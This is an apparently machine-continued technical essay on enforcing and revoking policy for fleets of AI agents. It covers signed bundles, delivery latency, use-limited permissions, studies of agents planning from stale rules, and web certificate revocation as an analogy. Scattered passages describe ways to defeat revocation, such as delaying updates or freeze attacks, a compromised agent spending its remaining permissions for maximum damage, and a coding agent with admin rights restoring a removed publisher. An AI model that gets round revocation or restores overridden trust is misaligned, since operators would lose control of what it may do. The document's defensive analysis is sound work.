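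The regular renewals are unpopular for other reasons too. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls them heartbeats, meaning regular signed messages that show an authorisation still stands, and describes them as "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because the threat they address is narrow. That threat is probably wider for a fleet of agents, because somebody who wants to defeat a payment block only has to delay it, and a network fault that keeps delivering an old copy of the rules from a cache has the same effect.

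Expiry checks also depend on the enforcer's clock. If the clock is a day behind, the enforcer accepts each timestamp for an extra day. TUF's specification acknowledges that many users' clocks appear to be wrong but does not solve the problem.

### How fresh the rules would be under 0029

0029 has no direct equivalent of TUF's timestamp; the nearest is the maximum age of a bundle, which is 365 days by default. Under that default, an enforcer that never received the payment block could keep loading the old bundle until a year after its creation. The publisher sets the creation time but cannot extend the year by post-dating it, because the enforcer rejects a bundle whose log entry is older than its stated creation time.

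The company could reduce the maximum age to one day, but it would then have to republish every bundle daily. The manifest includes the creation time, so updating that time changes the manifest's hash, and the log accepts only one hash for each version. Each day, every bundle would need a new version number and every machine would need a new lockfile. TUF avoids this by keeping the frequently renewed date in a separate file, which the signing service can update without changing the rules.

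The transparency log could shorten the delay, since a publisher can post a signed revocation there and an enforcer that consults the log will refuse the bundle. But 0029 also has to work at sites with no internet connection, so the lockfile stores the log's signed hash from the day of installation and the proof that the log contained the bundle's entry. The enforcer can check both without a network call. Microsoft expects connected machines to use the stored copies for routine loads too, to save time.

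A stored proof cannot cover later events. Suppose the company logs a bundle on 1 June, an offline site installs it the same day, and the company revokes it on 3 June. The revocation is a later log entry, so the stored hash doesn't cover it. The signature and the proof remain valid, so the site could load the revoked bundle for another 363 days. Sigstore uses log times to check whether a signer's short-lived certificate was valid at the moment of signing, which a later revocation doesn't change. To check whether anyone has since revoked the bundle, the enforcer needs a recent copy of the log or a recent signed statement from the publisher.

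Under 0029, operators can also revoke a bundle without the publisher's cooperation by adding its hash, or the hash of a compromised key, to the trust root. Microsoft presents this as a one-line change, but the operator still has to deliver it to every machine, and the enforcer reads the trust root when it starts. An agent that runs for three weeks without a restart might not be affected until it restarts. Microsoft recommends running the checks periodically as well as at each load, which would help if the operator also delivers the updated trust root.

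### Combining bundles from several publishers

A company may want rules from more than one source, such as its finance department and an outside compliance firm. Open Policy Agent (OPA) keeps the bundle from each source in a separate part of its store of rules and data. It doesn't guarantee which bundle loads first, and conflicting bundles can put it into an error state, so the OPA project advises organisations to combine their sources centrally where they can.

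Microsoft's proposal would combine them in the enforcer, in such a way that every refusal survives. The enforcer first gathers the refusals from all the bundles and only then considers the permissions. No bundle may remove another's refusal, narrow it or give it a lower priority. If A₁ and A₂ are the actions that two bundles permit, and D₁ and D₂ the actions they refuse, the agents may perform

(A₁ ∪ A₂) − (D₁ ∪ D₂),

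which means anything that at least one bundle permits and neither refuses. The formula assumes that the enforcer refuses actions that no rule mentions. The order of the bundles makes no difference to the result. Part of this idea is already in the toolkit's new policy layer, where a permission in a subordinate set of rules cannot cancel a refusal in the set above it.

Suppose the finance bundle permits payments up to $5,000 and blocks any payment to an account that isn't on the supplier list. The compliance firm's bundle permits payments up to $20,000 and blocks any payment to an account under sanctions.

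| Payment | Finance bundle | Compliance bundle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 to a listed supplier | Permits | Permits | Goes ahead |
| $800 to an unlisted account | Refuses | Permits | Blocked |
| $800 to a listed supplier under sanctions | Permits | Refuses | Blocked |
| $12,000 to a listed supplier | No rule applies | Permits | Goes ahead |

The $12,000 payment would surprise the finance department, which thought it had set a limit of $5,000. Its rules didn't permit larger payments, but they didn't refuse them either, and the compliance firm's rules permitted them. Refusals are the only rules that other publishers can't override, so the department has to write the limit as "refuse payments above $5,000". The company could also use the trust root to bar the compliance firm from writing permissions. The enforcer would then reject the firm's whole bundle, including the sanctions rule,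 until the firm published a version without permissions.

This method determines only how one enforcer combines the bundles it has loaded. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a separate proposal, concerns which organisation's rules apply when one organisation's agent calls another's tool.

Because refusals override permissions, a mistaken refusal is hard to undo. Suppose the compliance firm releases an update that treats every account without a country code as sanctioned, and the company's records have no country codes for its domestic suppliers. Most of the fleet's 40 payment calls a second now fail. The finance department can't fix this by adding a permission or an exception to its own bundle. It can wait for the firm to publish a corrected version, which then has to go through the log and into every lockfile. If that takes two hours, the enforcers could refuse as many as 288,000 calls.

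The company could instead remove the firm's bundle from the lockfile, which would also remove the genuine sanctions checks, or return to the firm's previous version. It can return only if the trust root's minimum version still allows it. Protection against rollback requires raising that minimum after each release, but a company that does so loses its quickest way to recover from a bad release. The firm could also revoke the faulty bundle, but a revocation in the log is permanent. If the firm revokes the wrong version by mistake, it has to publish the same rules again under a new number.

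For payments, this is usually a good trade-off, because the company can pay a supplier two hours late but may never recover money sent to the wrong account. It is less favorable when the refused action would have limited damage, such as cancelling a leaked password. A publisher that is allowed to write refusals can also stop the whole fleet, by accident or on purpose. Microsoft's sample trust root gives this power to the company's own publisher but not to a community publisher. The company would have to decide whether to give it to a compliance firm or a regulator.

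## Delivering updates and calculating how stale a rule can be

A signed bundle that blocks payments has no effect until an enforcer loads it. The number of payments that get through before then depends on how the company delivers the rule and how fast the agents work, so the company can estimate that number before it needs to block payments.

### Polling, pushing, streaming and checking on use

Open Policy Agent describes how OPA avoids downloading a bundle it already has. Each request includes a tag that identifies OPA's current bundle, and if that bundle is up to date, the server replies "not modified" and sends nothing else. If the example company's 2,000 enforcers polled every 15 seconds on average, the server would still answer about 133 requests a second, nearly all of them to report no change.

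A long poll, in which the server holds the request open, saves traffic only if the time limit on each request is long enough. OPA's sample limit is ten seconds. If all 2,000 enforcers reconnected as soon as the limit passed, they would send 200 requests a second, which is more than they would send with ordinary polling every 15 seconds. A five-minute limit would reduce this to about seven requests a second.

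With pushing, the centre starts the exchange. OPA has an interface that lets other programs write data into it, which an add-on called OPAL uses to pass on updates from a central server. The centre sends only what has changed, when it changes. But it has to know where every enforcer is, which is difficult when the company starts and discards agents all day. Silence can also mean either that no rule has changed or that messages aren't arriving. A regular heartbeat would distinguish the two.

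Streaming sends each change as a message over a connection that stays open. Open Policy Agent's *OPA Ecosystem / External Data* lists a commercial version of OPA that can take data from Kafka, a system that stores messages in order. An enforcer that loses its connection can later resume from the last message it read, whereas a pushed message may be lost if the enforcer is unavailable.

A few lost messages can account for most of the calls that enforcers let through under an old rule. Suppose a push reaches 99% of the company's enforcers in one second, and the other 20 learn of the change through an hourly poll. The 1,980 that received the push let through about 40 payment calls, while the other 20 let through about 720, or 95% of the total. If those 20 polled every two minutes instead, they would let through about 24. A company that pushes its rules therefore still needs to poll fairly often.

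Pushed or streamed updates can be small. In OPA, a small update is called a delta bundle and contains only changes to data, such as one new entry in a list of blocked tools. However, OPA cannot check a signature on a delta bundle, so anyone who controlled the server could write the changes. OPA also doesn't save delta bundles to disk. If an enforcer received the payment block this way and then restarted while the server was down, it would load its last full bundle, which doesn't contain the block. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data in OPA's memory, so a program that sends an empty list to mean "nothing new" would erase the list of blocked tools.

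Checking on use means consulting the centre about each action. OPA can do this from within a rule, but the project warns that the function it uses doesn't retry a failed request, so the calling program has to handle cases where no decision arrives. The check also adds delay, which Surapani and colleagues estimate may be tens to hundreds of milliseconds when it considers the agent's task and the chain of delegation.

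An enforcer can save that time by reusing earlier decisions. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, states that a saved decision is valid only while the policy version and the relevant facts are unchanged. The enforcer must therefore get the current policy version, by polling, push or streaming, before it reuses a decision.

Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test in which 256 concurrent operations drew on one budget with room for 50 transfers. Two ordinary methods of checking, one of them based on Cedar, let about 80 through, because many checks read the remaining budget before other transfers had reduced it. MasuGate, the paper's system, coordinates operations that share a budget and let exactly 50 through, as did a simpler method that processed all operations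 one at a time. Delivering rules faster would not have helped, because the rules were current and only the running total was stale.

### The four parts of the delay

Once the company has published a bundle, the delay at a polling enforcer has four parts:

staleness = waiting + fetching + checking + activating

Waiting is the time until the next poll. Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* lists a default of 60 to 120 seconds between downloads, six times the 10 to 20 seconds in the sample configuration described earlier.

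Fetching is usually quick but can slow down when many enforcers download at once. Suppose the bundle is one megabyte and the server can send 125 megabytes a second. If a long poll alerts all 2,000 enforcers at the same moment, sending every copy takes 16 seconds, which cancels much of long polling's advantage over polling every 10 to 20 seconds. A server that is slow to respond adds more delay. By default, OPA waits up to ten seconds for a reply to begin, and that limit doesn't cover the time to read the bundle.

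Checking a bundle's signature and file hashes normally adds little delay. But OPA keeps its old rules when a check fails, so if a bundle is faulty, there is no fixed limit on how stale those rules can become.

Activating means putting the new rules into force. OPA can report how long it takes to load a bundle. The default ranges for that measurement stop at about half a second, which suggests that OPA's developers rarely expect loading to take longer. At 40 payment calls a second, 20 calls can run under the old rules in half a second, compared with 4,800 during a two-minute wait for the next poll.

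In some products, certain updates take effect only after a person accepts them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches a company's central settings when it starts and then once an hour, according to Anthropic's *server managed settings*. Most changes reach a running session without a restart. But in an interactive session, the developer must accept changes such as a new hook in a dialog before they take effect, according to Anthropic's *managed settings*. If the developer is away, this delay can be longer than the hour between polls.

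Drafting, approval and any copying of data to the bundle server come on top of these four parts.

The company also learns late that an enforcer has been using old rules. By default, OPA uploads decision records every five to ten minutes, so the record of a payment allowed under the old rules may arrive long after the enforcer has loaded the block. Operators can set OPA to upload records immediately, and OPA can also send separate status reports on its bundles. However, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) argues that a report that a bundle has arrived doesn't prove that payments have stopped.

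### How many payments get through

Revocation latency measures the delay at the slowest enforcer, but the number of payments depends on the average delay across the fleet. If N agents each make v payment calls a second, and the average staleness is S seconds, then

payment calls after the order = N × v × S

For the example company, N × v is 40 a second.

Suppose the enforcers poll once an hour at staggered times. After the order comes, they take half an hour on average to poll. This gives 40 × 1,800, or 72,000, payment calls. Three-quarters of these calls occur in the first half hour, because every enforcer has the old rules at the start and only half still have them after 30 minutes.

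Staggering the polls makes the number of calls that get through predictable without changing the average. If the company started all its agents at 9:00 and they polled every hour on the hour, 2,400 calls would get through after an order issued at 9:59, and about 141,600 after one issued at 10:01.

Random gaps need a slightly different calculation, because an order is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps are spread evenly between a and b seconds, the average wait is

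(a² + ab + b²) / (3(a + b))

For gaps of 10 to 20 seconds, this gives about 7.8 seconds, slightly more than half the average gap, and about 310 payment calls.

| Delivery | Average wait | Payment calls, average | Payment calls, maximum | Requests a second when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly polling | 30 minutes | 72,000 | 144,000 | 0.6 |
| Polling every 60 to 120 seconds | 47 seconds | 1,870 | 4,800 | 22 |
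| Polling every 10 to 20 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 310 | 800 | 133 |
| Push that arrives in one second | 1 second | 40 | 40 | None |

The polling rows include only waiting time, and the figures in every row hold only if all the enforcers stay in contact. Moving from hourly polling to OPA's defaults prevents about 70,000 payment calls and requires the server to handle about 22 small requests a second, which is a modest load for a rule that may have to stop payments.

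The company could instead withdraw the agents' access at a cloud provider, but this takes time too. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an edited access policy typically takes two minutes to take effect, and "potentially 7 minutes or longer". If the company's payments depended on such a policy, the agents could make 4,800 calls in two minutes and 16,800 in seven. The estimate has no upper limit, so a company can't use it to guarantee a maximum delay.

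### Parakhin's bounds

Parakhin worked out similar limits in March 2026 by comparing permissions with the memory inside a processor. Each processor core keeps copies of data it uses often, and the hardware has to stop a core from using its copy after another core changes the original. An agent's permission is also a copy, made when the central authority granted it, and revoking the permission changes the original.

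The model includes two kinds of expiring permission. A lease ends at a set time unless the agent renews it. A use-limited permission ends after n operations, and the agent then has to ask the authority for a new one. The table gives the maximum number of operations an agent can perform under one permission after the authority revokes it, where v is the number of operations per tick (the simulation's unit of time), d is the network delay, c is the time between checks and T is the lifetime of the lease.

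| Method | Maximum after revocation | Settings in the sales simulation | Result at 100 operations a tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | v × d | d = 5 ticks | 500 |
| Lease | v × T | T = 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Checking on use | v × (d + c) | c = 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Use limit | n | n = 50 | 50 |

The last bound doesn't contain v. Suppose an agent has used k of its n operations when the authority revokes the permission. It can perform n − k more before it has to ask for a renewal, which the authority refuses. A faster agent reaches this limit sooner but can't exceed it. A slow network doesn't raise the limit either, since the agent can't continue without an answer.

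Parakhin calls the method in the third row "check-on-use", but the simulated agent checks only every 23 ticks, so it is closer to polling. An agent that checked every operation would have a c of zero. Parakhin also predicts the 2,400 as 100 × (1 + 23), which assumes a network delay of one tick, although the settings for that simulation give a delay of five. With five ticks, the bound would be 2,800. The result is still within that bound, but the "exact" match in the paper depends on the smaller delay.

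Parakhin ran each method ten times with different random seeds and got identical results every time, because nothing in the sales scenario is random. Such a simulation can show that the program implements the formulas correctly, but not how long a real network takes to deliver a revocation or how often delivery fails. The 120-fold difference between the lease and the use limit also follows from the chosen settings. With a lease of one tick instead of 60, the difference would be twofold.

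Parakhin's other two scenarios include randomness and are less favourable to use limits. In the scenario with the compromised payment agent, each of the ten agents has a 50% chance of acting in any tick. A push let through an average of about 15 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for leases, 32.3 for use limits and 35.3 for periodic checks. The use limit was 60 operations, which an agent takes about 120 ticks to use up at this rate. The results for use limits also varied the most from run to run, because they depended on how much of its allowance each agent had left.

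In the third scenario, the authority revokes a permission automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. Use limits let through an average of 16 operations, and leases let through 2,951. But the leases lasted 3,000 ticks, so none could expire during the 300-tick simulation. Periodic checks let through an average of 10.8 operations, compared with 108 for a push, because the agent checked often and the push took ten ticks to spread. No method was best in all three scenarios.

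### When a use limit helps

Suppose the example company gives each agent permission to make 50 payments, then revokes all of these permissions. The 2,000 agents could make up to 100,000 payment calls after the revocation. At one payment every 50 seconds, an agent with a full allowance would take about 42 minutes to use it. If the agents have used random amounts of their allowances, the average total is about 50,000 calls, compared with 310 for polling every 10 to 20 seconds.

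Reducing the limit to a single payment doesn't solve the problem if agents collect the permission in advance. Each of the 2,000 agents would have one unused permission when the order came, so the fleet could still make 2,000 payments. To prevent this, each agent would have to request permission just before it paid, which is the same as checking on use.

Limits on the number of uses suit agents that use a permission rapidly. An agent that performs 100 operations a second uses up a 50-use permission in half a second, whereas a one-minute lease would let it perform 6,000. With a limit of n uses, one operation in n has to wait for the authority to renew the permission. If a renewal takes one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a limit of 50 and 10% for a limit of ten.

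The company could also apply the limit to all of an agent's calls instead of only its payments. An agent making two calls a second would need a renewal every 25 seconds, and would lose the right to pay at its first renewal after the company revoked it. The fleet would make about 500 payment calls on average after the order, and at most about 1,000. The authority would have to handle 80 renewals a second.

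A permission can have both limits and end at whichever comes first. For one agent, the bound is then

the smaller of n and v × T

The two limits are equal when v = n/T, which is about 0.8 uses a second for 50 uses and a lifetime of 60 seconds. Agents faster than this reach the use limit first, while slower ones are stopped by the expiry time. An agent that performs 100 operations a second is therefore limited to 50 operations. The company's agents each make about 1.2 payments in 60 seconds, so the expiry time applies and the whole fleet makes at most about 2,400 payment calls. Parakhin recommends that agents faster than about ten operations a second not rely on expiry times alone. At that speed, an agent reaches a 50-use limit in five seconds.

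These bounds don't account for what the operations do. An attacker who controls an agent can use its last 50 operations to do the most damage possible, for example by making 50 payments of $5,000, which total $250,000. Parakhin acknowledges this as an open problem. For payments, limiting the total amount would address it more directly than limiting the number. Revocation also can't remove information the agent has already read.

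### Agents that plan from old rules

An old rule can also persist outside the enforcer. The agent may have read it in its prompt, written it in its notes, or inferred it from an earlier refusal. Loading a new bundle into the enforcer changes none of these, so the agent keeps planning by the old rule while the enforcer applies the new one.

Adding the new rule to the agent's context may not be enough. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the current value of something when an earlier value is still in the text. Even frontier reasoning models sometimes answered with the old value. When open-source models answered incorrectly, the researchers could often recover the new value from the models' internal activity, so the information was present but the models failed to use it. This gives companies a reason to remove the old version of a rule from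 the prompt when they add the new one.

Memories that depend on the old rule are harder to find. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates an earlier memory. Models often accepted requests that assumed the old situation, and they struggled to recognise that one change should invalidate related memories. An agent with the same weakness might accept that payments are blocked and still promise a supplier a transfer by Friday. The scenarios cover everyday topics, so the results are only indirect evidence of how agents handle company rules.

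*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested policy changes directly. Teams of two, four or eight agents prepared actions, and the policy changed along the way from allowing an action to forbidding it, or the reverse. The study tested each method on 240 cases, and the current policy authorised the action in 120 of them.

| What the agents used | Cases with a forbidden action | Authorised actions completed |
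|---|---|---|
| The policy as saved earlier | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| The current policy, reread | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| The current policy, reread, plus a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The saved policy produced the wrong result in all 240 cases, leading to action wherever the current policy forbade it and to inaction wherever the current policy allowed it. This was expected because every policy had been reversed, so the test is useful for comparing the remedies but doesn't indicate how often agents in normal use work from old rules.

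Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the forbidden actions. The version check then tested, just before the action, whether the proposal's records matched the current policy and the action's origin. It prevented the remaining forbidden action but also rejected 37 actions that the policy allowed. One case in 240 is too few to establish how much protection the check adds. A company might accept these wrongful rejections for large payments, where a mistake is expensive and a person can review the rejected ones, but probably not for routine file access.

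In a second test, Zhang and colleagues started with proposals that agents had already written under the old policy. The version check blocked all the forbidden ones, but none of the 120 authorised actions took place, because the agents had planned for the opposite rule. The researchers then told the agents what was wrong and let them write one new proposal each time, but none of these passed. When agents reread the current policy before writing anything, they completed all 120. The models in the paper, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, are well behind the strongest of late 2026, which may be better at correcting a proposal. Still, after a rule change it seems safer to have agents reread the rules and replan the affected step than to refuse a proposal and let them revise it.

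In the example company, an agent that hasn't been told about the payment block will keep trying to pay, and its enforcer will refuse and record each attempt. An agent that still follows the block after it has been lifted is harder to detect. Suppose the company fixes the payment tool and lifts the block at four o'clock. The enforcers load the new bundle within seconds, but some agents still have "payments are blocked" in their notes and keep skipping invoices. These agents make no payment calls, so the enforcers have nothing to refuse or record, and the company would have to look for unpaid invoices to find the problem.

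## What certificate revocation on the web teaches

Long before anyone ran a fleet of agents, web browsers had to deal with revocations that arrived late. A browser decides for itself whether to trust a website, using a list that the browser's maker delivered earlier, and someone has to tell it when a site's certificate is no longer valid. Engineers have tried six ways of doing this, and several failed for reasons that also apply to agents.

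### What a website certificate does

When a browser connects to a bank, it needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a file that ties the bank's domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A company or non-profit called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the signature if it can trace the signature back to an authority on its built-in list. This list serves the same purpose as an enforcer's trust root.

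A certificate authority may have to revoke a certificate before it expires because a thief has copied the private key or the authority issued it to the wrong applicant. A domain can also change hands before its certificate expires. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) counts about 33,000 certificates that were still valid after their domain had lapsed and somebody had re-registered it. Whoever holds the key to such a certificate could impersonate the domain's new owner.

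Revocation is routine. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) reports that on 31 October 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, counted 903 million unexpired certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones.

### Revocation lists and online checks

The most established method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Each authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, along with the date of the next list. A browser can download the list, check the signature and search for a certificate's serial number. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) gives the example of a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, that was issued on 22 April 2026 and valid until 1 May. A browser that saved this list could miss a new revocation for up to nine days.

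The lists are also large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the typical certificate depended on a 51-kilobyte list and that the largest list was 76 megabytes. A browser that checked properly had to finish downloading the list before opening the page. The load on authorities peaked in emergencies. In 2014, after a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed private keys, one authority's bandwidth bill rose by an estimated $400,000 a month.

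The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the list with a query about one certificate. The browser sends the serial number, and the authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but it may be out of date because browsers and servers can save it. The answer in APNIC's example was valid for seven days.

OCSP also let the authority see which websites people visited. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025. The service was also expensive to run. At its peak earlier that year, it handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second.

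### Why failing open defeats the check

If the authority doesn't answer, the browser must either connect or refuse. Most browsers connect, a form of failing open that web engineers call "soft fail". Browser makers had a commercial reason for this, since a strict browser would appear broken whenever a rival loaded the same page.

Even a reliable service leaves many requests unanswered at this scale. Korzhitskii and Carlsson, in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, sent millions of OCSP requests in 2020, and about 0.01% of those to Let's Encrypt timed out. At that rate, about 34 million of 340 billion requests a month would go unanswered, and a strict browser would block the connection each time.

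But suppose a thief has copied the bank's private key and the authority has revoked the certificate. To use the key, the thief has to direct victims to a fake server, for example by running the wireless network in a café. There the thief can also block the browser's OCSP request, which is normally unencrypted and easy to recognise. The browser gets no answer, so it fails open and accepts the revoked certificate.

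The check still catches administrators' mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that just over 0.6% of the certificates in use on servers were already revoked, apparently because administrators had replaced them on some machines and forgotten others. Nobody was blocking revocation checks in those cases, so a browser that made one would have detected the revoked certificate.

Failing closed would stop the thief in the café, but it would also let anyone who could overload an authority's servers make thousands of websites unreachable. Liu and colleagues still preferred failing closed. They argued that authorities could spread their answers over many servers and that customers would put pressure on unreliable authorities. Browser makers did not take this advice for ordinary websites.

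### Stapled answers

With stapling, the website's server fetches a signed OCSP response from the certificate authority at intervals and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to wait for a separate request, and the authority doesn't find out who is visiting.

But the thief's server can leave the answer out, and a browser that fails open will still connect. Must-Staple closed this gap with an instruction in the certificate for browsers to refuse any connection without a valid stapled answer. The thief could still reuse a "good" answer issued before the revocation until it expired, but industry rules at the time limited an answer's lifetime to ten days.

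Must-Staple was useful because a thief's server won't stop using a certificate when it is revoked. APNIC objects that stapling is roundabout, since a server notified that its certificate is revoked should just stop using it, but that holds only for honest servers.

Must-Staple failed because few websites adopted it. In 2015 only about 3% of certificates came from servers that supported stapling. A site with Must-Staple went down if its server couldn't get a new answer in time, so the owner risked outages to protect against a rare attack. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP*, a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the feature, and it began refusing those requests on 7 May 2025.

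### What browsers did in 2015, and later counts

Liu and colleagues tested whether browsers used any of these methods. They created their own certificate authority, made the browsers trust it, and built 244 test websites with different combinations of revoked certificates and unavailable revocation information. They then visited the sites with 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

No browser passed every test in its default settings. All except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when they couldn't obtain its revocation status. No mobile browser checked for revocation. The browsers on Android requested stapled answers but connected even when the answer was "revoked", so someone reading a server's records would have had reason to think the check was working.

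The same study found that authorities had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly after Heartbleed. Before that, the rate was just over 1%. Korzhitskii and Carlsson later tracked 49 million certificates that expired around March 2020 and found that 2.18% were revoked, mostly in one event after Let's Encrypt discovered a fault in its own checks. Without that event, the rate was about 0.6%. Schanck's figures for 2024 give about 1%.

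Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than three million certificates in that event but revoked only 1.7 million. Revocation can therefore be incomplete before any browser is involved, because the authority may not revoke every certificate it said it would.

Korzhitskii and Carlsson also found 589 revoked certificates whose status later changed back to "good". Certificate authorities didn't have to keep a certificate's status after it expired, and most deleted it soon after. A company investigating an agent's payments would similarly have trouble telling whether the agent had permission to make them if its records showed only which permissions were valid today.

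### Lists that the browser maker delivers

Chrome has not made ordinary OCSP checks since 2012. Instead, Google collects the authorities' revocation lists, selects some of the entries and sends them to every copy of Chrome as a CRLSet. The thief in the café can't defeat this by blocking a request, because the browser already has the list. The thief would have to block the browser's updates from the time of the revocation onwards. This is called a freeze attack, and it is much harder to carry out against somebody who has just walked in.

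CRLSets were weak because they left out most revocations. In 2015 Google limited the file to 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of all revocations in it. In 2024 Google began adding certificates that authorities had revoked because of a stolen or exposed key, and said Chrome would block them within 24 to 48 hours. Schanck found 28,669 certificates in the CRLSet of 16 October 2024 and, in a separate survey that day, 28,575 that authorities had labelled as key compromises, so by that measure the list was about the right size.

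The reason label is unreliable, however. Mozilla's August 2025 article *CRLite* says that about half of all revocations carry no reason, and that some owners probably prefer not to admit a security problem. Mozilla therefore decided to deliver every revocation.

Firefox's system, also called CRLite, makes this possible through compression. Mozilla's server reads public logs to find which certificates exist and downloads the authorities' lists to find which are revoked. It then builds a filter, a compact table that returns "yes" for every revoked certificate and, by mistake, for some good ones. Because Mozilla has a list of all the certificates, it can check each one against the filter and find these mistakes in advance. It then builds a second table to separate the revoked certificates from the good ones that also got a "yes". Firefox treats a certificate as revoked only if both tables return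 "yes", and the answer is exact for every certificate that Mozilla included.

Information theory gives a minimum size for such a file. If r of n certificates are revoked at random, identifying them takes about

n × H(r/n) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the certificates of October 2024, this minimum is about 8.8 megabytes, or eight bits for each revoked certificate. An entry in an ordinary revocation list averaged 304 bits in 2015. Schanck's file was 7.0 megabytes, which is below the minimum because the minimum was calculated for random revocations. In practice, some authorities revoke far more than others, and he saved space by compressing each authority's certificates separately.

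Mozilla could use the system only because its downloads became smaller. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed the original design, but by mid-2024 it would have required about 26 megabytes every ten days, too much to impose on every user. The new version averages 300 kilobytes a day, with a full file of four megabytes every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, which *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) dates to 1 April 2025. It reached Android in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). Connections also became faster, because a typical OCSP request had delayed them by 100 milliseconds.

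In tests with Firefox Nightly, the browser's experimental edition, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% were for certificates missing from the files, probably because they were very new or came from private authorities, and the remaining 2% came from users who had not yet downloaded a file. Even a small gap in coverage of new certificates matters, because authorities are most likely to revoke a certificate shortly after issuing it.

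The 12-hour interval is also only part of the revocation latency. Industry rules require certificate authorities to revoke within 24 hours in certain cases, so a day may pass after a stolen key is reported before Mozilla has a revocation to deliver.

A large emergency would make the files bigger just when every browser needed them quickly. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates that normally adds 0.29 megabytes to the file. If it had to revoke all 14 million certificates it had issued in one week, its share could grow to 10.6 megabytes.

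### Certificates that expire within days

Adam Langley, a Google engineer, proposed about 15 years ago that authorities issue certificates valid for only a few days. An authority could then "revoke" a certificate by not renewing it. The browser would not need to receive a revocation message, which an attacker could block.

Certificate authorities have begun to issue short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes certificates that last 160 hours. They are optional, and the default was still 90 days as of July 2026, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

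The whole industry is moving the same way, more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all in favour. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the timetable:

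| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

In July, the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed that the 2026 reductions were in force. According to heise online's *Web PKI*, Let's Encrypt plans to shorten certificate lifetimes faster, to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028.

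According to the ballot, a certificate becomes less accurate over time, and browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocations. APNIC replies that attackers now work in minutes, so 45 days is hardly better than 90. Each argument applies to a different problem. If something goes wrong at a random point in a certificate's life, half of that life remains on average, which is 199 days under the old maximum and 23.5 under the new one. That is a large improvement when a domain changes hands and stays with its new owner for years, but it doesn't help someone whose password a thief collects the same afternoon. Even a 160-hour certificate would expire too late to help them, since it would have 80 hours left on average.

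A website with a short-lived certificate depends more on its issuer, as does an agent with a short-lived token. Langley replied that a six-hour outage would not matter if certificates lasted several days. Such an outage would matter to a fleet whose permissions last only minutes.

Google's certificate authority postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop using it (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

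### Withdrawing trust from a whole authority

These methods can't revoke an authority's root certificate, the one at the start of the chain, because there is no higher authority to revoke it. The browser maker has to remove it from the built-in list or restrict it there. The list is only a few megabytes and rarely changes, so makers can deliver it with ordinary software updates.

Google used this power in 2025 against two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. In May it announced that Chrome would stop trusting by default any certificates they issued after 31 July, citing repeated failures to follow industry rules and make promised improvements. Chrome enforced this from version 139. Certificates issued before the cut-off continued to work until they expired, so their customers had time to switch to another authority.

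Chrome applied the cut-off to the timestamp from a public certificate log. Authorities write a certificate's issue date themselves, so they could have avoided a cut-off based on that date by backdating. Companies could still override Google's decision on their own computers by adding the authority's root certificate to the local list.

A policy authority could treat a publisher of policy bundles in the same way, by ordering every enforcer to refuse that publisher's new bundles but keep the existing ones until a replacement was ready. This would be suitable if the publisher had become careless. If someone had stolen the publisher's key, the company would have to reject the old bundles too, unless it could prove when the publisher had signed them. The override option also needs more care with agents, because a coding agent with administrator rights on a laptop might use it to restore a publisher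 the company had removed.

### What carries over to agents

The web's revocation delays would be far too long for the example company. The table shows how many payment calls its fleet could make before each method withdrew permission to pay, if the method's full delay passed first.

| Method | Delay | Payment calls in that time | If an attacker blocks the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | 9 days | 31 million | Most browsers connect |
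| OCSP | 7 days | 24 million | Most browsers connect |
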